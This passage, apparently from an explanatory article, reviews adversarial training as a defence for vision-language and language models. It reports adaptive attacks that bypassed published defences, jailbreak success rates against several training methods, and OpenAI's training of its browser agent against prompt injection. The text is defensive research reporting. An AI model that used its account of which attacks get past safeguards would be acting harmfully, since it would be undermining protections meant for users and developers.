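This is the 2017 problem with the original vector in place of the label. The budgets were 2/255 and 4/255, and 4/255 is the usual one for ImageNet. Models such as LLaVA keep CLIP's encoder fixed and connect it to a language model, so a developer can swap in the robust encoder without retraining the rest. In one demonstration, LLaVA with the encoder trained at 4/255 still described the image well under attack.

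An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to match perturbed images to the names of ImageNet categories. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), TeCoA overfits to those categories, and FARE avoids this by not using text. The paper proposes guiding the training with text again, but with richer text than category names.

Like other PGD-trained image networks, these encoders are trained to resist only small pixel changes, measured in one norm. They don't protect against attacks through the text prompt.

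### How the defences hold up

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. They concluded that only training against attacks optimized during training has ever given meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it used. The twelve defences did not include R2D2, CAT or latent adversarial training.

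*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested CAT and latent adversarial training with 100 harmful requests and five attacks. The fifth attack uses natural-looking prompts that work on many models, instead of strings tuned to one. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last column gives the share of questions answered on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

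| Training | Best of the first four attacks | Fifth attack | Any of the five | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent adversarial training | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT (text and embedding attacks) | 4% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

CAT and latent adversarial training look strong against the other attacks, but against the fifth they are only slightly better than no defence. Image classifiers had shown the same weakness when attackers switched to rotations or changed a few pixels. The two defences also reduce the share of harmless questions that the language models answer by about 20 percentage points.

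Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to training data. PGD finds bad perturbations around each prompt in the training set, but a few hundred prompts cover very little of what people can write. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to generate varied prompts that could lead to each harmful reply, then runs PGD on the embeddings of those prompts. In a separate experiment, raising the number of generated prompts per reply from one to 16 cut the fifth attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Generated images had similarly raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

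DAT's 36% probably makes it look more robust than it is, because the fifth attack and DAT's training prompts come from the same generation technique. A new kind of attack could succeed against DAT as often as the fifth did against CAT. DAT needs PGD as well as the new prompts. Without PGD, one of the older attacks still succeeded 88% of the time.

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) replace the equal average over training prompts with a weighted one. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to the prompts on which attacks do the most damage, but limits how far the weights can move from equal. This partly addresses Goodfellow's 2019 objection that the min-max objective averages over inputs even though an attacker can choose the input.

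### What developers use

Ordinary language models have also become harder to jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, reports that newer models did much better than older ones on HarmBench. The improvement was almost as large on a new set of requests that the models could hardly have seen in training, and fine-tuning two older models on HarmBench did not close the gap. The survey therefore attributes the improvement to better data, several stages of safety training, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model so that developers can fix what they find. Because it reached this explanation mostly by ruling out leaked test data, it can't show how much each measure contributed. It also finds that jailbreaks remain possible.

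Some developers say they use adversarial training. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a "newly adversarially trained model" for the agent in its Atlas browser, along with stronger safeguards around it, in response to new prompt-injection attacks that its own automated testing had found. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it trains an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, then continuously trains new versions of the agent against it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

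This training still alternates between attacker and defender, as in 2017, but the attacker is now another language model writing text. The training doesn't specify a set of perturbations or estimate the worst case, so success against this attacker doesn't guarantee success against a different one. OpenAI doesn't claim such a guarantee, and *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers ...* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company expects some of these attacks to persist.
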